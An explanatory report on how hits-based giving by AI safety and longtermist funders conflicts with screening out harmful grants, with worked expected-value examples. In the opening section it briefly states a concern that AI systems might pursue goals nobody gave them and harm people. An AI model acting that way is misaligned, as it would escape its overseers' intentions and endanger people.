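# Hits-based giving and screening for harm in longtermist and AI safety philanthropy

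## The funders and the two commitments

Hits-based giving is an approach to philanthropy in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to outweigh the failures. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, laid out the approach in a 2016 essay. It suits funders who work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), because hardly anyone can show in advance that a given piece of AI safety research will work. Several of those funders are also committed to trying to turn down projects that could do serious harm, and the two commitments conflict when a project is both promising and dangerous.

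Much of this funding is motivated by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some choices made this century could affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Critics dispute each step, and a common complaint is that nobody can check whether a grant made today improved the far future. The argument is easiest to make about human extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Longtermists will therefore spend a lot to reduce its probability slightly.

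AI is one possible cause of such a catastrophe. The central worry, as Coefficient Giving describes it, is that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. People who aren't longtermists also have reason to care about this, since a catastrophe in the next decade or two would mostly harm people who are already alive. Open Philanthropy made the subject a high priority in 2016 because its staff thought the problem was important, few others were funding work on it, and money could make a difference.

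When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) also argued that philanthropists in particular should pay for safety work, because competition gives AI companies a reason to spend too little on it. The rewards for a more capable system come quickly and go to the company that builds it, while the risks are distant and uncertain and fall mostly on other people.

### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By November 2025, Coefficient Giving had helped the couple give away over $4 billion. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its giving across all causes at over $1 billion for 2025. Its AI funding has grown very fast. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports commitments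 of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people and organisations into the field). The funder was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

AI is still only one of Coefficient Giving's causes. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the funder had committed a total of $4.5 billion for 2026–2028 to programmes chosen by GiveWell, a charity evaluator specialising in global health.

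The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Many researchers and organisations got their first funding from the LTFF. Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, calls the fund's remit "broadly longtermist", though in its last few years it dealt mostly with AI.

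The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Parikh, who led the fund, said that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable, and that other funders had by then set up large AI safety programmes. The LTFF's successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team and started with about $1 million. The old managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining balance. They planned to spend it mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round that was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million the first time it ran.

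Some of the same people also run the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which grew out of the LTFF and funds only AI projects. According to the fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, it launched in December 2023, after the LTFF had made hundreds of AI grants totaling over $20 million over five years. It pays for technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators advises a wealthy funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from a round with twelve evaluators. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

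Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs pooled funds. One of these, the Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) puts the fund's last grant round in late 2026, about the same time as the LTFF's. Manifund is a website where people post projects publicly and visitors can see how much each one has raised. Its *Long-Term Future Fund* page includes sums as small as $657, raised for a pilot series of four forecasting meetups in Washington.

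These organisations differ greatly in size. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much to AI safety as the LTFF had granted in its whole existence, so the judgment of one funder's staff may decide whether a large and potentially harmful project goes ahead. The small funds matter because they often encounter people and ideas first, before there is any record to judge them by. Some of the funders also support the same efforts. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the ARM Fund were all due to put money into the first Lightcone Commons round.

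### Four terms

The *expected value* of a project is the sum of its possible results, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates this with two grants of $1 million, one that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and another that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (for the second, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500), so a funder who considers only expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one.

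A distribution has a *heavy tail* (or fat tail) when rare extreme results account for much of the total. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, of which 99 prevent 10 deaths each and one prevents 9,000. That one grant accounts for about 90% of the deaths prevented, so judging the funder by a typical grant would greatly underestimate its impact. Lundin expects the Transformative AI Fund's results to look something like this, with most grants achieving little or nothing and an occasional big success making up for the rest.

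The extreme outcome can also be harmful. If the hundredth grant instead caused 9,000 deaths, the funder would have done a great deal of net harm even though the other 99 went well.

*Downside risk* is the chance that a project leaves the world worse than it would have been without the funding. For example, a charity might campaign for a new law so badly that legislators turn against the idea for years. If everyone ignored the campaign instead, the funder would have wasted its money, but that alone does not count as downside risk. Coefficient Giving also uses the example of a botched advocacy campaign, and accepts that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a bad outcome.

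A *funding bar* is the least expected good per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. If the bar is one expected death prevented per $2,500, both of the $1 million grants described above clear it, at $2,000 per expected death prevented. If the long shot's chance of success were 5% instead of 10%, it would cost $4,000 per expected death prevented, and the funder should reject it.

In AI safety, nobody has real data for this calculation. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful when the goal is something like reducing the probability of a global catastrophe. In those cases, its staff rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against each other. There is still a bar for funding, but it is a matter of judgment, as is any estimate of harm that a grantmaker weighs against it.

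### Two meanings of "risk"

Funders and donors use the word "risk" for two different things, the chance that a grant achieves nothing and the chance that it does harm. Coefficient Giving means the chance of achieving nothing when it describes the second $1 million grant as much riskier than the first. Later in the same set of principles, its staff consider the risk of harm when they ask how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided.

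Both commitments also appear in AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*. The fund's managers are open to work with a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough, such as a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore. They also try to screen out grants with a high enough probability of doing serious damage. They compare their approach to venture capital, but note that an investor in a failed startup usually loses only the stake, whereas "bad grants can end up being actively harmful".

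The funders worry about two harms in particular. One is work that significantly speeds up AI progress, which would leave less time to develop protections. The other is "safety-washing" (by analogy with greenwashing), which is work that makes a dangerous AI system look safe and so encourages complacency.

Confusion over the word "risk" has practical consequences for donors. EA Funds once labelled the LTFF "medium-high risk", referring roughly to the chance that a grant would have little or no effect. One of the fund's managers thought that people who objected to its "risky" grants were mostly bothered by the possibility that managers were steering money to their friends. Parikh uses the word for the legal and reputational risk that unusual grants created for the fund's host organisation. These are real concerns for anyone running a fund, but whether a grant embarrasses its funder is a separate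 question from whether it harms the world.

In this report, a *speculative project* is one that will probably achieve nothing but has little chance of doing serious harm. A *risky project* has a real chance of doing serious harm, whatever its chance of success. A capable team with a sound plan and an excellent record can still propose a risky project, and its competence may add to the risk if the harm would come from the project working as planned.

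### A pair of grants

Imagine that two applications, each for $200,000, reach the same fund in the same week.

The first proposal is speculative. A mathematician wants to spend two years on an odd theory of how an artificial agent could reason about its own future decisions. Most people who read the proposal cannot see what it has to do with any existing AI system. The grantmakers give the theory a 2% chance of becoming the foundation for something important. If it fails, the project will produce only a few papers that hardly anybody reads.

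The second comes from a team of engineers with a method for training AI agents to carry out long tasks more reliably. They reasonably argue that a reliable agent is easier to keep safe. The grantmakers think the engineers may be right, but they also notice that AI companies would adopt the method at once and could use it to build more capable systems sooner, which is exactly the kind of harm that worries the ARM Fund's managers.

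We can compare the two grants using invented numbers, in arbitrary units of good. The mathematician has a 2% chance of producing a result worth 500 units, so that grant has an expected value of 0.02 × 500 = 10. The engineers have a 30% chance of making AI safer, worth 100 units, and a 10% chance of speeding up AI development in a way that does 200 units of harm; otherwise the effects roughly cancel out. Their grant has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 10.

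| | Speculative grant | Risky grant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result | 2% | 30% |
| Value of a good result | +500 | +100 |
| Chance of harm | about 0% | 10% |
| Size of the harm | none | −200 |
| Expected value | +10 | +10 |

The two grants cost the same and have the same expected value, so either both clear a funding bar or neither does. A funder who goes strictly by expected value should be indifferent between them. Many people would still hesitate over the engineers' project, and it is not obvious that they are right to, because the grantmakers already subtracted 20 units for the harm it might do. Is there a good reason to hold it to a different rule, such as a higher bar or a veto?

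## How hits-based giving selects grants

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote its 2016 essay on hits-based giving partly for people who knew him from GiveWell, which he had co-founded. GiveWell recommends charities based on published evidence. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that had little evidence behind it and a more than 90% chance of failing, if the expected value was high enough. Most of the essay is about how to find such work. Karnofsky discusses possible harm in a few sentences, mainly as a reason to investigate a proposal for longer.

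### Why back long shots?

Karnofsky's essay gives the example of two $1 million grants, one safe and one a long shot, which he considered equally good. He thought most other funders had stronger views than he did about whether to gamble or stick with what works. He did not start from a preference for risk, but he argued that a funder who compares grants by expected value will often end up choosing the gamble. His arguments drew on history, venture capital, and what philanthropists can do that other institutions can't.

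The historical argument for hits-based giving rests on a few enormous successes. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid a team of agricultural scientists, including the future Nobel laureate Norman Borlaug, to breed better crops for poor countries. The work began in Mexico and spread, and India went from importing wheat to exporting it. By some estimates this "Green Revolution" saved a billion people from starvation. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill when governments had no interest in it. Karnofsky discussed both cases with the podcasters Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, which gives the size of McCormick's cheque as $40,000. A funder with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar.

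The case studies are open to the charge of survivorship bias, since people remember the donors who changed the world and forget the ones who achieved little. Karnofsky replied in a footnote that he wasn't choosing from a huge number of cases, because even before their famous gifts these donors would probably have appeared on fairly short lists of the main philanthropists interested in their issues. That helps a little, but even a few donors can make many grants, as a foundation the size of Rockefeller did. By 2018 Karnofsky himself was calling the case studies "cherry-picked", though the size of the successes still impressed him. The examples show that huge successes happen, but not how many failures a funder should expect for each one. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to get someone to investigate that question.

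Open Philanthropy noted in the essay that it had picked the examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. One was the long campaign by conservative donors to change the American legal profession, which Karnofsky later described as amazing to some people and terrible to others. A philanthropist with that much influence can do great damage by backing a bad idea. So the history supports looking for long shots, but also checking them for harm.

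Karnofsky's second argument was that philanthropists have less money than governments or investors but much more freedom. They don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide audience, so they can fund early ideas and wait decades for results. Cari Tuna made the same case in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), contrasting philanthropy with governments, which answer to voters, and businesses, which answer to shareholders. This is a good argument for funding the mathematician with the odd theory of artificial agents, whom hardly anyone else would pay. But the same freedom also lets a foundation persist with a harmful project, because the people it hurts can't vote it out as they could a government.

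### The venture capital analogy

The third argument compares philanthropy to investing in startups. Karnofsky pointed readers to *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012), an essay by a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator. The companies Y Combinator had funded were together worth about $10 billion, and two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, accounted for about three-quarters of that. Graham estimated that a big winner could return 10,000 times the original investment. An investor who backed one such winner and a thousand companies that returned nothing would therefore still get back about ten times the total invested.

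Graham also argued that the best startup ideas tend to look bad at first, because someone would already have acted on an obviously good one. He added that the vast majority of ideas that look bad really are bad. Karnofsky similarly expected his ideal grant to sound strange or unattractive when he first heard about it.

Graham's calculation works only because a failed company can't return less than zero to its investors. If a startup poisons a river, the people downstream are harmed, but the investor loses only the stake. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that applies ideas from venture capital to charity, made this point about limited liability companies, whose value to shareholders can't fall below zero however much harm they do. The commenter made the same objection to "prospecting for gold", a popular metaphor for hits-based giving, because nobody can find a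 negative amount of gold.

A philanthropist has to count a grant's effects on everyone it affects, because the purpose of the grant is to help people. A failed grant can therefore be worth much less than zero, and Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the worst failures may be as extreme as the best successes. The venture capital analogy is still a good guide to speculative projects, but not when failure could do harm.

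Karnofsky didn't discuss this difference. He thought a hits-based approach suited philanthropy even better than investing because philanthropists have more freedom. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* adds that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt. That is a fair point about the funder, which planned to give the money away in any case, but it doesn't apply to the people a grant might hurt, who may have a lot to lose.

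### Which safeguards does the funder give up?

Karnofsky listed several rules that he considered sound in most settings but wrong for hits-based giving. He tested each rule by asking whether it would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable. If a rule would have blocked the Green Revolution, a hits-based funder shouldn't follow it.

A *screen* is any step in a funder's process meant to stop harmful projects. Most of the rules on Karnofsky's list exist for other reasons, but several would also stop some harmful projects, so a funder that drops those rules loses some of its protection against harm.

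A funder who stops requiring a high chance of success loses almost no protection against harm. Under that requirement, the funder would reject the mathematician and view the engineers with the new training method more favorably, though only the engineers could do serious damage.

**Strong evidence.** Karnofsky argued that good evidence takes money and sustained effort to produce, so an idea that already has it has usually attracted other funders. He also thought policy work and scientific research were inherently hard to test in advance. Demanding evidence does screen out some harmful projects, since a trial can reveal harms such as a drug's side effects. It would probably not screen out the engineers' project, because they could run an excellent trial showing that their method makes AI agents more reliable, and AI companies would adopt it for that reason.

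**Expert consensus.** Open Philanthropy sought experts' views but was willing to side with a minority of them. Not requiring consensus is a bigger loss, because experts can sometimes foresee a harm before there is any evidence of it. Karnofsky gave Wiblin and Harris an example from research by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser. Promoters of nanotechnology, and possibly of cryonics, seem to have set back their own fields by seeking publicity without building ties to working scientists, which made their subjects disreputable in universities. Scientists in neighbouring fields could have warned a funder about that, and Karnofsky was anxious to avoid the same mistake in AI safety.

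Karnofsky also said a funder should go against the majority when someone who understands the subject as well as anyone makes a convincing case, and there is a decent explanation of why others would reject the idea even if it were true. He advised against it if every expert disagrees and the funder can't find anyone equally knowledgeable on its own side. Wiblin objected that people with odd views always have a story about why everyone else is wrong. Karnofsky agreed that such a story is never enough, and said he also tries to work out what universities, governments and other institutions are good and bad at before concluding that they have missed something.

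That is a reasonable way to avoid funding nonsense, but it works less well for avoiding harm, because one knowledgeable enthusiast can satisfy it even if several equally knowledgeable people think the project is dangerous.

**Avoiding controversy.** People whom a project would hurt have a reason to object loudly, so a funder that avoids controversy will avoid some harmful projects without evaluating them. It will also avoid many good ones. Karnofsky pointed out that all his historical examples were controversial, and a funder that avoided controversy would never have paid for the birth control pill. Dropping this rule seems right, provided that someone still checks whether a project's opponents are correct.

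Karnofsky worried that grantmakers would avoid good grants if they had to justify them publicly. At Open Philanthropy, a staff member therefore made the case for a grant internally, and other staff wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky still wanted the public version to give the main pros and cons. But outsiders who saw a danger would usually learn about the grant too late to stop it.

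Many of the people whose judgment Karnofsky trusted most were his friends, and he lived with some of them. He thought barring them from advising him or applying for money might make him miss some of the best projects, which he expected to account for most of the funder's impact. Instead of keeping a strict distance from friends, staff would disclose their relationships to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, learn the key issues for themselves, ask how their friendships might be distorting their views, and consult colleagues without such ties.

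These precautions are worth having, but they all depend on the funder's own staff. Outsiders have had less information since August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. Besides the usual worry about favouritism, a close circle of friends can share a blind spot. If everyone a grantmaker trusts believes that a certain line of AI research is safe, the grantmaker may never hear a serious argument that it isn't. Money makes this worse. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that nearly everyone who advises a philanthropist hopes for a grant now or later, and that people in that position are reluctant to criticise.

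### Who can stop a grant?

Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to decide on each grant. He thought a compromise among many people would probably be defensible but was unlikely to be extraordinary. His ideal grant had a *champion*, a grantmaker who strongly favoured it and argued for it among colleagues. The champion would know the field deeply and be excited about someone whose approach few others appreciated. When Karnofsky asked about possible failures, the champion would already have thought about them.

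In 2016 every grant still needed approval from both Karnofsky and Tuna. By 2018 they had loosened this with what Karnofsky called the 50/40/10 rule, which applied to the total value of each programme officer's grants:

- For at least 50%, the officer had to convince Karnofsky and Tuna that the grants were good.
- For another 40%, the two of them only had to see how they might agree if they knew more.
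- For the last 10%, the officer could send a very short email, and the grant went through if they didn't respond within 24 hours.

Karnofsky and Tuna did not have to believe in that last group of grants. They would step in only if they saw "a major red flag or a downside risk". So the funder kept a check for harm even when it cut almost all of its process. The check was limited because two busy people had a day to notice a danger from a few lines written by the person who wanted the grant. It would work best for obvious dangers, and the engineers' project doesn't look dangerous at first sight.

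### The worst plausible case

The essay addresses harm in general terms. Since a funder can rarely work out expected value properly, Karnofsky suggested considering how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided.

Karnofsky used the best case as a rough measure of a project's importance. He used the worst case to decide how cautiously to approach the project and how much work to put into finding counterarguments before going ahead. The mathematician's project has the better best case. Only the engineers' project has a bad worst case, so a grantmaker following this advice would spend longer on that proposal and talk to more people who might object to it.

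That is sensible advice, but it only covers how to investigate. Suppose the grantmaker spends a month on the engineers' proposal and still thinks there is a 10% chance of harm. Open Philanthropy set no limit on how bad a worst case could be, so the grantmaker must again decide by judging expected value. The advice also depends on someone imagining the right worst case at the start. A grantmaker who thinks of the engineers' project as ordinary safety research may see no reason for extra caution.

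Karnofsky set further limits when he distinguished a "hits-based mentality" from arrogance. He thought a funder could put a lot of money into a controversial idea with little evidence behind it, but should be open about its doubts and work hard to understand the case against the idea. It should also respect other people and refrain from deception, coercion and anything else that violates everyday ethics. He thought people convinced of their own unusual ideas had done a great deal of harm by deciding that the ends justified the means.

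The ban on deception and coercion is the essay's firmest protection against harm, since Karnofsky made no exception for projects with a high enough expected value. But it only covers how people behave, and the engineers could be honest, careful and considerate and still speed up the development of dangerous AI.

### The 2025 rewrite

Coefficient Giving replaced the essay with a shorter page soon after changing its name. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, listed the new page on 19 December among the funder's publications since the November launch. The argument is largely the same. The page keeps the Green Revolution and the pill as examples but replaces the conservative legal movement with the March of Dimes, the charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Hardly anyone regrets the polio vaccine, so readers of the new version are less likely to notice that other people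 can see a philanthropic success as a disaster.

The new version is more cautious about risk. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and it acknowledges that "failed high-risk bets can have real costs". It sees both as practical reasons to sometimes favour a safer grant, even when a riskier one looks better on paper. It doesn't specify whether those costs include harm to other people or only things like wasted money and staff time.

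The more important change is in the role of the worst case. Karnofsky had used it to decide how careful to be, whereas Coefficient Giving now aims for projects "where the worst case is acceptable". This could mean that some outcomes are too bad to risk at all, in which case the funder should turn down any project that might cause one, however high its expected value. It could also mean that the worst case is acceptable given what the project might achieve, which amounts to judging the project by its expected value. The second reading fits better with the funder's stated goal of maximising expected value. The first would rule out a lot of ambitious work unless the funder also set a probability below which it could ignore a disaster.

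Coefficient Giving has also brought back part of the evidence rule. It still doesn't require strong proof that an approach works, but it looks for people with good track records and tries to fund only projects with clear goals and outputs. If staff can't tell what success would look like, they don't fund the project. Grantmakers also forecast the odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out. These changes should reduce the number of grants that achieve nothing. They would do less to prevent harm, because a skilled team with a clear plan, like the engineers, would easily meet these standards, while the mathematician might not.

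The new version leaves out some of the essay's limits. It doesn't discuss friendships with grantees and has no equivalent of the passage on deception and coercion. The funder can decide quickly, and took one grant from proposal to approval in three days.

Coefficient Giving gives several examples of grants that have achieved less than it hoped. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology for controlling malaria-carrying mosquitoes, advanced the science but haven't yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but the US government never authorised most of the proposed spending. Some of its science grants produced research that didn't advance the field, and others stalled. None of these grants did harm, and the examples don't include the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

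The funder's leaders talk about failure in much the same way elsewhere. When Stanford PACS asked Tuna where philanthropy should take risks and where it should be more cautious, she talked about how to distinguish a promising bet from pure speculation, which concerns whether a project will work. Her main regret was being slow to fund work on lead poisoning, which does irreversible damage to children. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expressed the same regret in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025. They have a point, since a funder that spends years making sure a good project is safe lets people come to harm in the meantime.

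Perhaps very few of the funder's grants have done harm, but harm is also harder to spot than failure. When a research project stalls, the grantmaker can see that the results never arrived. If the engineers' method worked and AI companies adopted it, the project would meet all its goals, and the funder might well count it as a hit even if it did harm.

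## What changes when a project can do harm

A funder doesn't need to catch every harmful grant if even the worst do only slight damage, because one hit will make up for dozens of them. But if the worst grants do as much harm as the best do good, a funder that ignores them may well leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that funders should take this second possibility seriously, because the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of good results also support a heavy tail of bad ones.

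### Is there a heavy tail of harm?

Effective altruists claim that a few projects do far more good than most, and have mostly defended this with examples of huge successes, studies that compare charitable programmes, and the observation that charity is an inefficient market. Kokotajlo and Oprea think each argument also applies to harm.

Karnofsky's list of successes is easy to match with a list of disasters that well-meaning people have caused. But neither list is a good guide to how often such outcomes occur. Governments also caused many of the worst disasters, using powers that no grantmaker has.

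The comparative studies are less help, because researchers can measure how good the best projects are without looking at the worst ones. For example, *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* tests for a heavy tail using the 30 most cost-effective interventions from one study and the 20 most cost-effective climate policies from another, so its results are no evidence about the worst interventions or policies.

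The market argument extends better to harmful projects. Investors fund a good business opportunity until it stops being exceptional, and firms that make things nobody wants go bankrupt. Charity has neither mechanism, because the people who pay for it aren't the ones who benefit. An outstanding charity can therefore be short of money for years while a harmful one keeps raising it. Victims complain and courts award damages, so a visibly harmful project should struggle more than a useless one, but this offers little protection when the harm is hard to see or falls on people who aren't born yet.

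One of Kokotajlo and Oprea's own arguments starts from how a project produces its effects. The good that a bednet charity does depends on how many people use the nets, how many bites each net prevents, how many of those bites would have caused malaria, and so on. Multiplying many independent factors like these gives roughly a log-normal distribution, with a long right tail.

Multiplying factors together produces a heavy tail only if the factors vary a lot. If an increase of one standard deviation multiplies a project's value by about 1.65, the best 1% of projects produce only about 3% of the total good. If it multiplies the value by 7.4, they produce about 37%.

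A more basic difficulty is that a log-normal quantity can't fall below zero, so the argument covers only the size of a project's effects. It needs a further premise about whether those effects are good or bad. If a tenth of projects of every size do harm, there will be one huge disaster for every nine equally huge successes. If people check big projects more carefully, disasters will be rarer than that. The engineers' new training method may be a case where the size of an effect doesn't indicate its direction. The more AI companies adopt the method, the larger its effect will be, whether it mainly makes AI safer or mainly speeds up AI development.

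The crowding-out argument is that starting a project may stop someone more competent from taking it up. If the founder fails where the other person would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the gain from the founder's success would have been.

Suppose a newcomer displaces someone else working toward a goal of value V. The newcomer has probability q of succeeding, and the displaced person would have succeeded with probability p. If the two chances are independent, the newcomer does V of good with probability q(1 − p) and V of harm with probability p(1 − q). In a neglected field, where q might be 10% and p only 1%, the probability of good is 9.9% and the probability of harm is 0.9%. In a crowded field, with q at 35% and p at 30%, they are 24.5% and 19.5%. Crowding out could therefore be a serious problem in a crowded field, but hits-based funders usually look for neglected ones. The calculation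 also assumes that only one party can work on the goal, which is often false.

Finally, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that anyone who hasn't studied an intervention should be unsure of its value by many orders of magnitude. That seems right, but it describes what a funder knows rather than how projects turn out, and ignorance alone is no reason to think great harm is as likely as great good.

I don't think these arguments show that the bad tail is as heavy as the good one. But they do undermine estimating the value of a class of projects from its best member, a shortcut that Kokotajlo and Oprea attribute to the philosopher William MacAskill. If the worst projects can be bad enough, a class can be net-negative in expectation even when almost every project in it does good.

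### How accurate does a screen have to be?

Austin Chen of Manifund and Jeff Kaufman argued about this in 2023, in the comments on Linch (2023), *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Linch, who worked on the LTFF, had warned new donors that other funders may have turned a project down for good reasons they couldn't publish. Chen doubted that Manifund should spend much effort on the problem. He thought longtermist funding was more like investing in very young startups than admitting a class at Harvard. Avoiding bad choices matters a lot in admissions, he wrote, but a startup investor can accept 99 duds as long as they don't miss the next Facebook.

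Kaufman made the familiar objection that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a longtermist funder's grants can also do harm. The funder might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or back someone with poor judgement about dangerous information. Chen agreed that this was a real consideration but doubted it deserved much weight. He thought its weight depended on how the good and bad results compare, and illustrated this with two imaginary sets of 100 projects, which I'll call the mild and severe portfolios.

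| | Mild portfolio | Severe portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1 at +1,000 | 2 at +1,000 |
| Harmful projects | 4 at −100 | 3 at −1,000 |
| Projects with roughly no effect | 95 | 95 |
| Total | +600 | −1,000 |

Chen thought a funder facing the mild portfolio should keep making long-shot bets, but that careful filtering would start to matter a lot with the severe one. He guessed that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, and that the best ones often don't look good at the outset. His example was his prediction-market company, Manifold, which Y Combinator had turned down and which looked "pretty sketchy" when it won an early grant. The example fits Graham's view of startups, but it isn't evidence about how much harm the worst projects do.

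We can work out when a screen is worth having. Let B be the total benefit a funder expects from its hits, and H the total harm it expects from its harmful projects. A screen that stops a share s of the harmful projects and a share f of the hits prevents sH of harm and loses fB of benefit. If running it costs c, it pays when

sH > fB + c.

Leaving the cost aside, this means that s/f must be greater than B/H.

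In the mild portfolio, B is 1,000 and H is 400. The ratio s/f therefore has to exceed 2.5, so the screen must be more than 2.5 times as likely to stop a harmful project as to stop a hit. A screen that catches three-quarters of the harmful projects and has a 20% chance of losing the hit gains 300 − 200 = 100 units. If the chance of losing the hit is 40%, the same screen produces a net loss of 100 units. The required ratio is hard to reach if hits and harmful projects look alike at the application stage, and they often might, since both can be strange, ambitious and unpopular with experts.

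In the severe portfolio, B is 2,000 and H is 3,000, so s/f only has to exceed two-thirds. Even a screen that is somewhat more likely to stop a hit than a harmful project would improve the portfolio, because the portfolio is net-negative in expectation and almost any way of funding less of it helps. Rejecting half the projects by tossing a coin would gain 500 units on average, and rejecting all of them would gain 1,000.

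A funder in that position should therefore compare funding projects through its screen with closing down. If the screen loses a fifth of the hits, the remaining ones are worth 1,600 units, and the screen must stop at least 47% of the harmful projects for the portfolio to do any good. So a low threshold means that this is a bad set of projects to fund without a good screen, not that poor screening is good enough.

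The cost c includes delays and good applicants who give up, as well as staff time, so it is easy to underestimate. Manifund had consulted other funders on only two of its roughly 20 grants, and Chen thought such checks were worthwhile mainly for grants above about $50,000. Linch described an application that raised minor concerns. While Linch was trying to investigate, another funder funded the project, apparently without making the same checks, and as far as Linch could later tell, none of the concerns came true.

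H is the hardest number to estimate because it has to include disasters that haven't happened yet. If each project in the mild portfolio also had a 1 in 500 chance of doing 10,000 units of harm, the 100 projects together would add 2,000 units of expected harm. The total would fall from +600 to −1,400, and the break-even ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 0.42. There would still be an 82% chance that none of the projects caused such a disaster, in which case the funder's record could look just like Chen's mild portfolio and the funder might never learn that its grants were net-negative in expectation.

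### The value of a rejection

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, gave new grantmakers some arithmetic in 2026 that seems to favour spending less time on rejections. He measures projects against the funding bar, so $1 million spent exactly at the bar produces $1 million of value. Finding a project at ten times the bar and moving $1 million to it gains $9 million of value, while funding one at 1.5 times the bar, or rejecting one at half the bar, gains only $0.5 million. He therefore advises grantmakers to look for more outstanding projects instead of agonising over marginal cases.

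His examples all have positive value, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. Rejecting a $1 million project valued at minus ten times the bar prevents $10 million of harm and frees $1 million to spend at the bar, for a gain of $11 million.

| Decision about $1 million | Gain in value |
|---|---|
| Fund a project at 10 times the bar | $9 million |
| Fund a project at 1.5 times the bar | $0.5 million |
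| Reject a project at half the bar | $0.5 million |
| Reject a project that would achieve nothing | $1 million |
| Reject a project at −10 times the bar | $11 million |

Stopping a very harmful project is therefore worth slightly more than finding a very good one, and eleven times as much as stopping a useless one. This is a reason to spend more time investigating the engineers than the mathematician, even though both proposals have the same expected value. Further research on the mathematician's theory can save at most the price of the grant. Rejecting a harmful project only helps if nobody else funds it.

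Grantmakers rarely know in advance whether a project will help or do harm. Suppose a proposal will do either ten times as much good as a grant at the bar or an equal amount of harm. Rejecting it loses $9 million in the good case and gains $11 million in the bad one, so a funder maximizing expected value should reject it once the chance of harm passes 45%. At 40%, the project's expected value is still twice the bar, and the funder should accept it unless harm deserves more weight than an expected-value calculation gives it.

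Stein-Perlman's rule for small grants takes harm into account. He suggests funding anything within the grantmaker's area that seems great, provided it is hard to imagine regretting the grant much more than wasting the money. A speculative project passes because wasting the money is about the worst it can do.

### Counting harm as zero

All these calculations assume that someone subtracts the harm. If V is the value of a project's outcome, the project's expected value is E[V]. A person who counts harmful outcomes as zero calculates E[max(V, 0)] instead, which is higher by the expected harm.

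That mistake raises the apparent value of the engineers' project from 10 units to 30, making it look three times as valuable as the mathematician's when the two are actually equal. If the possible harm were 1,000 units instead of 200, the true expected value would fall to −70, but the apparent value would still be 30, so a worse possible outcome would never deter this person.

Retroactive funding can give investors these incentives. In its simplest form, a funder waits until a project's results are known and pays for the ones it likes. To get money to projects at the start, advocates propose *impact certificates*, which are shares in a project's good results. Investors buy them early, hoping to sell them later to a charitable funder at a higher price. People who trade these certificates form an *impact market*.

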